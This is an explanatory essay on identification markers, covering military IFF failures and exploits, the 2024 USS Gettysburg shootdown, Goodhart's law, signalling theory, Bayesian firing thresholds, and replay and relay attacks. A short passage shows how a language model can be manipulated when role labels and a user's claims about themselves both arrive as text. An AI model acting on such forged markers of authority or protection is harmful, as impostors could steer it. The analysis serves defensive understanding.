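# When the markers an AI uses to recognize who it protects can be forged

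## Markers, friends and unknowns

Some systems must spare or protect people they cannot recognize directly. A warship's air defences must not fire on the fleet's own aircraft, and a website may have to treat children with more care than adults. Both rely on markers. A marker is an observable sign that people or machines take as evidence that its bearer, the person, object or program showing it, belongs to a certain class. A red cross on an ambulance is a marker, and so is a date of birth typed into a form. The protected class is the class that a system must not harm or must treat with special care. In air and naval warfare, the usual marker is electronic. Under identification friend or foe (IFF), which dates from the Second World War, a device called an interrogator sends a radio signal, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft or ship replies automatically.

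When a radar operator sees a dot moving towards the ship and the interrogator's signal gets no reply, someone has to decide whether to shoot. The crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg faced that decision in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts, and the Gettysburg ran the group's air defence. The cruiser fired at two of the F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that both fliers in the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and that the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

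The fault was in the cruiser's own IFF, which had been failing on and off. Some replies were stale, some did not display and some did not match the shared radar picture. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift, which took over while the jets were returning, did not know about the fault. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators describing the crew's state of mind as "expectation and false belief". The crew thought that IFF and Link 16, the data network connecting ships and jets, were working, so they took a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft when the cruiser's own equipment was at fault.

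### What a question over the radio can confirm

IFF is one tool for the larger task of combat identification, the military's term for sorting contacts (whatever the sensors have picked up) into friend, enemy, neutral or unknown, well enough to decide whether to fire. Unlike the other labels, "unknown" describes the observer's knowledge, and every unknown contact is one of the other three.

IFF is a form of cooperative identification, which depends on the bearer doing something, such as answering a signal or displaying painted insignia. Non-cooperative identification uses traits that the bearer does not deliberately send, such as its shape, its flight path, or the slight shift that a jet engine's spinning blades add to a radar echo. In *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, pointed out the limit of cooperative systems, which "are really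 just friend identifiers".

For a reply to appear, the aircraft must carry a compatible transponder that is switched on, working and loaded with the current cipher key. The ship that sent the query must then receive the reply and display it against the right dot. If any of these steps fails, the ship sees no reply, just as it would with an enemy. The audit office of the US Congress complained in *Combat Identification Systems* (GAO, 1995) that Army and Navy systems which could cost more than $4 billion would identify only friends who carried compatible equipment. Even close allies can lose compatibility. When NATO moved to its present standard, Mode 5, its members had to fit new hardware because the older Mode 4 equipment does not work with it, as European Security & Defence explains. A friendly aircraft that carries only Mode 4 equipment cannot answer a Mode 5 query.

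Positively identifying a contact as an enemy requires non-cooperative evidence, which is always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property that matters. The type of a weapon was a good proxy for its side during the Cold War but a poor one in the Gulf War of 1991, when Syria, then an American ally, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France. Movement also misled soldiers in that war, who mistook some lost American armoured carriers on their own side for Iraqi ones because the carriers were cutting across the general direction of advance.

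Civilians and neutrals fit this scheme badly because they are neither friend nor foe. An airliner lacks the military keys, so to a military interrogator it looks like an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. It does send its identity and altitude to air traffic controllers, but that reply is unencrypted and proves much less. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, notes that engine-blade echoes should separate fighters from transports but will not necessarily separate military transports from civilian ones, because some share an engine, as the Boeing 757 and the military C-17 do. People on foot carry no transponder, and the medical staff among them rely on painted signs such as the red cross.

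How a crew treats an unknown then depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when it may fire. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted the defenders of an aircraft carrier with fighters that defend a wide area. Because a carrier is a single target of enormous value, its defenders assumed during hostilities that an approaching aircraft was hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat. The fighters had further layers of defence behind them and could let a doubtful contact go, so they assumed that it might be friendly until they had positive evidence that it was hostile. Tank crews are closer to the carrier's defenders in their approach, because a tank that shoots second may not survive.

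Recent experience, as well as rules, affects which aircraft gunners judge hostile. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, though nobody had taught them to. The Truman's escorts had spent several hours fending off missiles and drones, according to *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025), an Associated Press report. The Gettysburg was guarding the carrier just after an attack, and its crew wrongly trusted its IFF display. In those conditions, the lack of a friendly IFF signal was especially dangerous.

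### False foes and false friends

A system that sorts people by markers can make two kinds of error. A false foe is a member of the protected class whom the system treats as an adversary, as the Gettysburg treated the Super Hornets. A false friend is an adversary whom the system accepts as a member of the protected class. In describing these errors, the Office of Technology Assessment groups neutrals with friends, which makes sense because the system should not fire on either.

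An enemy can be mistaken for a friend without forging anything. On the morning of 7 December 1941, the radar crew at Opana, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, reported a flight of incoming aircraft. The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site* recounts that the officer who took the report, Kermit Tyler, knew that American B-17 bombers were due and told the crew not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor, but the report fitted what Tyler expected. Eighty-three years later, the crew of the Gettysburg believed that no friendly aircraft were left in the air, and their radar contacts fitted that belief too.

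When the false foe is on the shooter's own side, an attack on it is fratricide, or friendly fire. The Pentagon dropped the term "friendly fire" on 6 December 2026, two days after an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz in an encounter with another US aircraft. The official phrase is now "incorrect targeting", Frank reported in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*. "Fratricide" is more exact, because "incorrect targeting" could also describe a mistaken strike on a hospital, although the Pentagon applies it only to attacks on American or allied forces.

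Reducing the risk of firing on friends tends to raise the risk of missing enemies, and vice versa. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated this with two curves. As precautions against fratricide grow stricter, losses to friendly fire fall while losses to the enemy rise, and total losses are lowest at some level of fratricide above zero. Better information, however, can reduce one error without adding to the other. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment with an identification device on an M16A2 rifle. The device's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the shooters engaged, but not how many threats they missed. This is encouraging, but the reported statistics imply only a dozen shooters, and an experiment that small could easily fail to detect a modest rise in missed threats.

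Marker failures are also only partly to blame for friendly fire. In a set of 58 direct-fire fratricides from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced from Army data, misidentified targets account for 26 per cent and failures of coordination for 45 per cent. The Navy's summary of the Gettysburg case, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group, but does not mention IFF. The full investigation described the IFF faults but still found the decision to shoot wrong given all the information the commanding officer had, so a silent transponder was not the only evidence available.

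### How a marker misleads

There are six ways for it to happen, and half of them need no adversary.

| What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| The marker is missing | A guest has left her wristband at home, and the doorman turns her away. |
| The marker is unreadable | The ink on a patient's allergy bracelet has washed off. |
| The marker is on the wrong contact | Two suitcases swap tags, and each flies to the other's destination. |
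| Someone forges the marker | A driver parks with a photocopy of a neighbour's disabled badge. |
| Someone exploits the marker | A thief chooses victims by the conference badges round their necks. |
| The rightful holder misuses a genuine marker | A night guard lets himself in with his own pass and robs the stockroom. |

Missing and unreadable markers mostly produce false foes. An American Patriot missile killed the two crew of a British Tornado in March 2003, which European Security & Defence attributes partly to the jet's faulty IFF. At the Battle of Barnet in 1471, the Earl of Oxford's banner was in plain view, but his own Lancastrian side misread its emblem as Yorkist and shot at his men. The failure on the Gettysburg was also in reading the marker. Someone looking at a blank screen cannot tell whether the transponder or the reader has failed, and so cannot tell which one needs improving.

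Binding is the link between a marker and the one bearer it belongs to, and it fails when a marker is attached to the wrong contact. This can happen even when everyone is honest. The Association of Old Crows' *Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF)* explains that an IFF reply is a message, not a radar echo. The equipment therefore has to match each reply to an echo, which wartime sets did by range. A contact's identity can also be lost in flight. A surveillance aircraft may follow a plane from an enemy airfield, lose it when it passes close to a friendly plane, and then be unable to tell which echo is which. Pilots sometimes identify one aircraft in a formation and deliberately treat the rest as hostile too, which they call guilt by association. This is usually right, but it fails when one of the aircraft is a friend in pursuit.

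Forgery means showing a marker one is not entitled to, whether by copying, replaying, relaying or stealing it, and it produces false friends. The standard defence is authentication, which checks that the party named on the marker issued it and that nobody has altered it. This exposes an invented marker but does less against a stolen one, because the marker is genuine and only its binding to the holder is false.

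Exploitation is the use of a genuine marker against its bearer. Someone the marker was not meant for reads it and correctly identifies the bearer. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy able to trigger IFF replies would learn where friendly forces were and who they were. Its first requirement for any such system was that using it must not significantly increase the user's danger. If a system does significantly increase that danger, its bearers have a good reason to switch it off, and then their own side sees no marker.

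Better technology helps least when the rightful holder of a marker misuses it. Suppose an ambulance crew carries ammunition under its red cross. The sign is real, it is on the right vehicle, and the crew has authorization, meaning permission from a competent body to bear it. Every check on the marker succeeds. The error is to infer that because the vehicle is an ambulance, it is doing an ambulance's work, which no inspection of the sign can test.

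### Protection and authority

A marker can determine whom a system must not harm and, separately, whose instructions it may follow. A valid IFF reply should stop a missile crew from firing at an aircraft, but it does not entitle the pilot to direct the ship's guns. A service that knows a user is a minor owes that user more care but will often let the user decide less.

Both questions came up in the Red Sea. After the Gettysburg opened fire, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The call was very strong evidence that friends were in the line of fire, but it was a plea, not an order. Marine Corps Times reported that the battle watch captain did not direct anyone to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

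On a warship, rank and procedure keep markers of authority separate from markers of protection. A language model can confuse them more easily because both arrive as text. A role label, which marks a passage as coming from the model's developer, a user or an outside source, bears on authority, while a user's remark that she is fifteen bears on protection. A model that treated such remarks as instructions would obey anyone who claimed to be vulnerable. A model that instead used authority to decide whom to protect would protect only the people entitled to give it orders. The sections that follow are mainly about protection and discuss authority where AI systems confuse the two.

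## What a reply or a silence proves

Crews learn how far to trust a marker mostly from its record. If 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answered the interrogator in exercises, and nothing hostile ever did, a reply looks like near-proof of a friend. There is an argument that such a record flatters the marker, and it has four premises:

1. The system cannot observe whether someone belongs to the protected class.
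2. It therefore acts on a marker.
3. The marker's measured reliability reflects conditions before anyone had a reason to fake it.
4. Acting on the marker gives adversaries that reason.

So a marker will be less reliable in the future than it has been in the past, whether it is a radio reply, a red cross or a typed birth date.

This is a version of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. His name now covers several ways a proxy can stop matching what it stands for, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. In the regressional kind, choosing the cases with the highest proxy scores also selects for errors that raised those scores. In the extremal kind, pushing a proxy to extremes can carry it to a region where the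 old relationship no longer holds. In the causal kind, the regulator, meaning whoever acts on the proxy, can break the link by intervening. In the adversarial kind, an agent with different goals can break it. Premise 4 concerns the adversarial kind.

In their simplest model of it, a regulator wants G but can only measure M = G + X, where X is noise. An agent who knows which measure the regulator uses can look for cases where X is high and its own goal is also served. If the noise averages zero, what the agent selects for has no correlation with its goal across all cases. Among the cases that pass the regulator's threshold, however, the correlation is positive, so the regulator's filter helps the agent. Likewise, an enemy pilot needs only the part of the measurement that is unrelated to friendship, so he gains nothing by becoming friendlier.

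Manheim and Garrabrant discuss incentives separately, as "cobra effects", named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. A ship that spares whatever replies also unintentionally rewards the enemy for replying.

Researchers sometimes attach this warning to their own measurements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) charted how a proxy score for a language model's answers diverges from a better "gold" score. The paper cautioned that the pattern might not hold once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models in its experiments were too weak to do.

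### Where the argument fails

Premise 3 is partly false for markers secured by secret keys. Confidence in a reply made with such a key comes from a mathematical argument about what someone without the key can compute, and that argument already assumes a determined forger. But the argument shows only that someone with access to the key produced the reply. Evidence about who holds the key, and about binding, often does come from times when nobody was trying hard to cheat.

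Premise 4 assumes that faking benefits the faker. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when it does not, using the example of an employer who cannot observe applicants' productivity and so judges them by their education. One group of applicants produces 1 and the other produces 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level y\* and 1 to everyone else.

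A less productive applicant who reaches the required level is left with 2 − y\*, while one who doesn't try gets 1, so he stays away if y\* is above 1. A more productive applicant is left with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as y\* is below 2. Only the more productive applicants therefore meet a requirement between 1 and 2. Everyone meets a requirement below 1, and nobody meets one above 2. An identification procedure can likewise be so easy that enemies get through it or so burdensome that friends skip it.

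The separation works because education is harder to get for the group it is meant to screen out. Spence used the word "signal" only for attributes that a person can change, and called unchangeable ones, such as age, "indices". A birth date typed into a form describes an index, but it is itself a signal because the person can change it, and a false date is as easy to type as a true one.

Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that animals' signals, too, stay honest because they burden the sender. A peacock's long tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch. A male that survives with one has passed a test that a weaker male would fail, and in Zahavi's view this handicap prevents bluffing.

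The idea became very popular, but Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, then showed mathematically that an honest signal can be stable even if it costs its sender nothing or benefits it. Its stability depends on the trade-off the sender would face if it exaggerated. That is good news for protective markers, because a wounded soldier or a child is in no position to send a costly signal. A friendly transponder can reply at almost no cost and still deserve trust, provided that the same reply would be very costly for an enemy. Legal penalties for abusing a protective sign work in the same way, because they fall only on the abuser.

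Making a reply expensive to send is not enough, however, if the adversary has more to gain from sending it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if AI gave it overwhelming power, could convince rivals that it would not use that power to destroy them. They argue that spending heavily in advance would not convince them, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being believed, so it would spend just as much and wait to attack. An attacker who needs one false reply to reach an aircraft carrier has similar reasons to spend heavily on it.

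### When faking gets cheap

A marker can also become easier to fake while staying the same, as happened with job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for work with a short written proposal. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success among those hired.

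Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that wrote the letter for them. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52 per cent. Employers could not tell which letters the tool had written, so the correlation also fell for letters written without it, and people who still tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit.

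How much harm this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no written signal and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool arrived, but employers were by then relying more on workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. That favours established workers over newcomers. An AI that falls back on track records will likewise have trouble recognizing a friend it has not encountered before.

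The studies show a marker losing value because imitation became easy, as the argument predicts, although these applicants were not enemies and many could do the job. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which easier imitation can have either of two effects. Able applicants may have to produce much more to stand out, and the extra work can exceed the effort AI saves them. Alternatively, able and less able applicants may end up sending the same thing. Evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, helps to tell the two groups apart again.

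### A hundred contacts

A numerical example shows how forgery changes what a reply or a silence proves. Suppose a ship meets 100 contacts, 90 friends and 10 enemies, and 95 per cent of the friends reply when the ship interrogates them. The other friends have faulty equipment or the wrong key. An enemy replies only if it can forge a reply.

| | No enemy forges | Half the enemies forge |
|---|---|---|
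| Friends who reply | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Enemies who reply | 0 | 5 |
| Friends who are silent | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Enemies who are silent | 10 | 5 |
| Share of repliers who are enemies | 0% | 5.5% |
| Share of silent contacts who are friends | 31% | 47% |

The percentages come from Bayes' rule, which combines how common friends are with how often friends and enemies each stay silent. Without forgery, the probability that a silent contact is a friend is (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1), or 0.045 / 0.145, which is 31 per cent. The figure is this high, even though only one friend in twenty fails to answer, because friends outnumber enemies nine to one.

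Forgery makes replies less trustworthy, and it also weakens the case for firing on silent contacts. Enemies who forge replies leave the silent group while friends with broken transponders stay in it, so a larger share of the silent contacts are friends. If 95 per cent of enemies forged replies, they would reply as often as friends do, and the crew could learn nothing from either a reply or a silence; if all of them did, every silent contact would be a friend.

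The chance that a silent contact is a friend also depends on the share of friends among all contacts. With 50 friends and 50 enemies and no forgery, fewer than 5 per cent of silent contacts would be friends. A crew that wrongly believes all its own aircraft have landed, as the Gettysburg's crew did, starts by assuming that almost no contacts are friends.

### When to fire

Whether 31 per cent is low enough to shoot depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a contact is a friend, C_f the cost of hitting a friend and C_m the cost of letting an enemy pass. Firing has an expected cost of p × C_f, and holding fire has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_m. Firing is the cheaper choice when

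p × C_f < (1 − p) × C_m, or p < C_m / (C_m + C_f).

If hitting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy pass, the ship should fire only when the probability that a contact is a friend is below 1/10. A silent contact is a friend with probability 31 per cent if no enemy forges replies and 47 per cent if half do, so the ship should hold its fire in both cases. If one missed enemy counts as 1 unit of harm, firing on all the silent contacts would do 40.5 units of harm to friends in either case. Letting the silent enemies pass would do 10 units without forgery and 5 with it. For silence alone to justify firing at these stakes, friends would have to reply 98.8 per cent of the time if no enemy forged, and 99.4 per cent if half did.

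If hitting a friend is only twice as bad as letting an enemy pass, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. The ship should then fire on silent contacts when no enemies forge, and hold fire when half of them do. If letting an enemy pass is nine times as bad as hitting a friend, which is closer to how a carrier's defenders think under attack, the threshold is 90 per cent and the ship should fire on silent contacts in both cases.

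These harms are hard to quantify. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* lists unnecessary risk to one's own forces and missed opportunities as consequences of mistaking enemies for friends. It also mentions that a force may have to pause when it cannot identify a contact with enough confidence, which the formula leaves out. Waiting for a second piece of evidence is often the best response to a silent contact, but it always has a downside.

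### The rule changes the forging rate

The table assumed that half the enemies forge a reply. In practice, enemies choose whether to forge, and their choice depends on how the ship treats a reply. A ship that counts killing a friend as nine times as bad as missing an enemy never fires on silence alone. A silent enemy gets past this rule as easily as a forger does, so enemies have little reason to forge.

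The ship that counts killing one friend as equal to missing two enemies should fire on silent contacts if no enemy forges, but that gives enemies a reason to forge. Once more than 10 per cent of them do, friends make up over a third of the silent contacts, and the ship should stop firing. Enemies then have no reason to forge, and once they stop, the ship should fire on silent contacts again.

In game theory, a cycle like this has an equilibrium in which both sides mix their choices. Suppose that a forged reply always works, and that the enemy loses k by forging one and L by being fired on. If the ship fires on a fraction r of silent contacts, forging is worthwhile when r × L is greater than k. The two sides are in equilibrium when one enemy in ten forges and the ship fires on a fraction k/L of silent contacts. Real crews don't choose at random, but the result shows that the higher k is, the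 more often the ship can fire on silent contacts without making forgery worthwhile. When k exceeds L, the ship can fire on every silent contact and enemies still have no reason to forge, which is the exception to premise 4.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem adversarial classification. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes a game, due to Dalvi and colleagues, in which an adversary alters its examples so that a classifier mislabels them, and incurs a penalty for each alteration. The classifier minimizes its own losses, assuming that the adversary plays as well as it can. Adaptive adversaries do the most damage to a classifier designed without them in mind. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models an attacker whose aims are not simply the opposite of the defender's. The enemy pilot is such an attacker, since he wants to get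 through and may not care whether the ship hits a friend.

A measured forging rate therefore applies only to the rule in force at the time. If a navy finds few forged replies while its crews treat replies as one clue among many, it has learned little about how often people would forge them if a reply guaranteed safe passage. Stricter checking can also change how people behave. In Vaccari's model, raising the minimum capacity for hard evidence sometimes leaves the employer knowing less, because the company selling the AI switches to customers of lower ability.

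### Adding a signal and removing one

An enemy can fake the absence of a signal as well as its presence. By blocking a friend's reply, it can make the friend look like a foe. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists both tactics together, as input "spoofing and filtering", among the failures that can occur when agents interact.

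Patell and Guest compare how hard it is to hide a signal and to fabricate one, using two speculative arms-control devices. The first is a weapon that stays locked until its owner is attacked, so an attacker who wants to keep it locked has to hide the signs of the attack. The second disables its owner's assets if the owner strikes first, so an adversary who wants to trigger it wrongly has to fabricate signs of a strike. They suggest that hiding a signal often means jamming it, which may be easier than fabricating a properly authenticated message. With physical sensors such as radar or seismic detectors, the reverse may be true, because producing a false alarm can be easier than suppressing every trace of a real event.

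The comparison also applies to IFF, though they were not writing about it. A secret key makes a false reply hard to produce but doesn't help a true one arrive. Suppose that interference cuts the share of friends whose replies get through from 95 to 50 per cent, and that no enemy can forge a reply. The silent group now contains 45 friends and 10 enemies, so 82 per cent of it is friendly. A crew that knows about the interference will give the silence less weight. A crew that doesn't know will still assume that 31 per cent of the silent group is friendly. If that crew uses the 33 per cent threshold, it will fire on ten times as many friends as it expects to.

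Painted signs have the opposite weakness. Anyone can paint a red cross on a roof, but it is hard to remove one from somebody else's hospital. Smoke or darkness will still hide it.

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot treats a missing marker as proof that someone is not human. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm human beings. Yet on Solaria, a planet whose people have apparently left, a robot overseer attacks a visiting captain, D.G. Baley. According to the plot summary in the Asimov Fandom wiki's *Robots and Empire*, one of his companions works out that the overseer counts as human only those who speak with a Solarian accent. It accepts that Gladia, a native of the planet, is human, though even that does not override its instructions to destroy intruders. Baley points out that the definition also endangers Solarians, since a robot might attack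 one of them over a slip of accent.

A good mimic could fool the overseer, but the worse fault is how the overseer interprets a wrong accent. When a crew hears no reply, the contact is unknown and may be a friend. The overseer treats a speaker with the wrong accent as certainly not human, so p is zero. Zero is below C_m / (C_m + C_f) however large C_f is, so the robot would not have held back however highly it valued human life.

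## How electronic identification was exploited, imitated and secured

The first users of IFF reasoned much as the overseer on Solaria did. According to *General IFF Principles*, part of a wartime US Navy manual for radar operators, enemy aircraft lacked the new equipment, so an operator could identify them as hostile from the missing pulse alone. But the manual estimates that only about 80 per cent of American transponders worked properly all the time. At that rate, in the earlier example of 90 friends and 10 enemies, 18 friends would send no pulse, and nearly two thirds of the 28 silent contacts would be friendly.

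Radar without IFF was worse at telling friend from enemy. German bombers began following British squadrons home across the Channel, sometimes flying among them. British operators mistook them for the returning aircraft they expected, and the first warning was the sound of bombs. The Germans did not need to forge a marker because British aircraft did not yet carry one.

### Transponders that answered anyone

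The British Mark II transponder, which the Royal Air Force (RAF) fitted widely from late 1940, responded to ordinary radar pulses. Its receiver swept the frequencies that British radars used. When it picked up a pulse, its transmitter sent one back on the same frequency, which enlarged the aircraft's mark on the radar screen. Each new radar on a new frequency required another version of the transponder, so the Mark III used a separate radio band for identification. A small interrogator beside each radar sent a signal on that band, and one type of transponder could reply to all the interrogators.

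A Mark III receiver swept through its band about every three seconds and triggered the transmitter whenever it picked up an interrogation signal. A pilot could check his set by plugging in earphones and listening for the transmitter switching on and off. If he heard nothing, he could not tell whether the set had failed or nobody was interrogating it.

Neither model could check where a pulse came from, so both replied to any pulse of the right kind. At long range, the reply was much easier to detect than a radar echo. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and the reflection spreads out again on its way back. A transponder's reply is a new pulse that travels only the return journey, so it weakens with the square of distance. Doubling the range reduces an echo to a sixteenth of its strength and a reply to a quarter. Friendly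 operators used the replies to follow aircraft whose echoes had faded.

The Germans discovered the same advantage partly by accident, according to *German Sigint Success in World War II*, an extract from a post-war US Army report. Their listening stations on the Channel coast first picked up IFF signals near the end of 1940, and they soon learned the signals' purpose from radio traffic and prisoners. Each set contained an explosive charge to prevent capture, but a British pilot mistook a German airfield in Normandy for his home base and landed his fighter there with the set intact. The Germans built a transmitter to trigger the sets, but it achieved almost nothing. Allied jamming then led them to develop a radar on other frequencies, which happened to match those of the IFF. Its operators saw an odd extra mark on their screens, which they called the *Flamme* ("flame") and at first ignored.

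Once they understood the *Flamme*, it almost doubled their effective range. They could also tell units apart by the different patterns in the replies. In Italy they had struggled to distinguish the RAF's 205th Bomber Group from its 38th Transport Group, because both kept excellent radio discipline. The transponder replies let them recognize the bombers during assembly and predict the strength and course of the raid. The transport group dropped supplies to partisans, who carried no transponders, but the group's own replies gave away the drop zones and the areas where the partisans were gathering.

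The Allies found out in January 1944, when Enigma decrypts revealed that Germany was plotting British and American bombers at twice the normal radar range, according to *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Crews had orders to switch off their IFF over enemy territory, but one pilot who forgot could give away a formation of hundreds. Some experts therefore wanted to abandon IFF.

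The arithmetic supported the experts. If each pilot in a formation of 300 had only a 1 per cent chance of leaving his set on, the chance that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. But the experts' case for flying without IFF was much stronger for the flight out than for the flight home, when bombers without it would again look just like the Germans following them. The Allies kept IFF, though it plainly failed the Office of Technology Assessment's later test that an identification system should not endanger its users.

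### Perfectos and Combat Tree

German aircraft had the same weakness. From 1941 they carried a transponder called the Erstling, which replied to Germany's Freya radars. The RAF built a device called Perfectos that triggered the Erstling and worked out the aircraft's direction and distance from the reply, so RAF crews could find German night fighters without a radar of their own. An earlier RAF device, Serrate, detected the night fighters' radar but gave no distance, so crews needed their own radar for the final approach.

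As Perfectos took effect, German losses rose quickly in late 1944, and the Germans began to suspect the Erstling. They ordered pilots to keep it off until they approached their own airfields, where it protected them from German anti-aircraft guns. A pilot who forgot to switch it back on risked being shot at by his own side.

American F-4 Phantoms over North Vietnam carried a radar-guided missile that could hit targets more than ten miles away, but at that distance their crews could not tell whom they were shooting at. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001), a US Air Force study, describes how crews came to distrust such shots and went back to identifying targets by eye. By 1972 a handful of F-4s had Combat Tree, which interrogated the beacons that North Vietnamese MiG fighters carried so that their own controllers could follow them. This let the Americans use the enemy's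 cooperative marker as non-cooperative evidence. A reply positively identified an enemy, which ordinary IFF cannot do.

Even with a Combat Tree reply, a crew could fire beyond visual range only if it was certain no friendly aircraft were in front of it. Air Force and Navy fighters came in from different directions and used different radio frequencies, and targets sometimes changed at the last minute. On 29 July 1972, the lead F-4 of Cadillac flight tracked one group of MiGs with Combat Tree and lost it during a turn. The crew then locked the radar onto a second group, thinking it was the first. A Navy controller confirmed that the target was hostile, and the crew destroyed a MiG they never saw.

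An American F-4, Trigger 4, went down in the same battle, and some pilots long suspected that Cadillac had hit it. Nearly 29 years later, Harmer, Anderegg and their team synchronized five cockpit tapes and concluded that a MiG had shot it down. The suspicion was still reasonable, because the first group, which Combat Tree had identified correctly, was no longer on the crew's radar when they fired.

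North Vietnamese pilots also learned to switch off their IFF transponders. *Making a MiG-Killer* (Hankins, 2019) attributes this to Teaball, an American operation that from August 1972 combined intercepted radio traffic with radar to track MiGs. Switching off the transponders made the MiGs harder to follow but cut the pilots off from their ground controllers, who had been their chief advantage. A pilot who also kept radio silence risked being hit by his own side's missiles.

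Exploiting an enemy's signals also risks alerting the enemy. American intelligence officers refused for years to pass intercepts to fighter pilots, partly because using them too often would have shown the North Vietnamese that someone was listening. The RAF took the same risk each time Perfectos helped it shoot down a night fighter.

### Recording, relaying and reflecting

The enemy learned to imitate IFF soon after learning to trigger it. According to the wartime manual, both the Germans and the Japanese had "some luck" building airborne devices that replied to American interrogators. The first of these devices sent only one kind of pulse. A Mark III reply was a pattern of four elements, each a short pulse, a long pulse or a gap, and the operator could choose among six patterns. Commanders changed the valid pattern during the day, but it could stay the same for six hours. An experienced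 operator could read a pattern in about 24 seconds, and an enemy who picked up the signal could presumably read it just as quickly.

Using a marker for a second purpose caused trouble even without enemy interference. The Mark III had a special reply for aircraft in distress. One carrier force used it to signal that the enemy had broken through the outer line. When a patrolling pilot with engine trouble switched it on, the force prepared for an attack that never came. Anderson warns more generally against using one authentication mechanism for more than one application.

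In a replay attack, an adversary records a valid reply and sends it again later. Car thieves did this from about 1995 with devices that recorded the radio code from an owner's key. Manufacturers responded by doubling the length of the code, which made it much harder to guess but no harder to record, so the thieves' devices still worked.

The remedy is to send a different challenge each time, a method engineers call challenge and response. The ship sends a random number, N. The friendly transponder encrypts N with a secret key, K, and returns the result, written {N}K. The ship makes the same calculation and compares the two. An attacker cannot reuse a recorded reply, because it was computed from an earlier N, and cannot compute the new reply without K. The US Air Force began research on cryptographic IFF after 1952, when civil air traffic control adopted the wartime type of system and the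 Air Force began to worry about how widely people would use it.

Checks that a message is fresh are easy to get wrong. An early prepaid electricity meter in South Africa accepted any valid code that differed from the last one, so customers could buy two cheap codes and alternate them indefinitely. A ship that picks a new random number for each question avoids this fault without having to store every reply it has received.

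An adversary can answer a fresh question without breaking the cipher by relaying it to somebody who has the key and passing back the answer. The mathematician John Conway observed that anyone can get at least a draw against a chess grandmaster by playing two of them at once by post and sending each one's moves to the other. Car thieves now relay signals between a parked car and a key inside the owner's house. British car thefts rose 56 per cent in 2017, although about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved plugging equipment into the car.

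The best-known military example may never have happened. In the late 1980s South Africa was fighting in northern Namibia and southern Angola, where Cuban pilots flew MiGs for the Angolan side. A South African air force officer told Anderson that several MiGs had waited near the border until South African bombers were attacking a target in Angola, then flown openly towards the South African air defences. The defences sent IFF challenges, which the MiGs passed to Angolan ground stations, and the stations transmitted them to one of the bombers. The bomber's transponder answered correctly, the answers were relayed back the same way, and the air defences let the MiGs through to bomb a South African camp.

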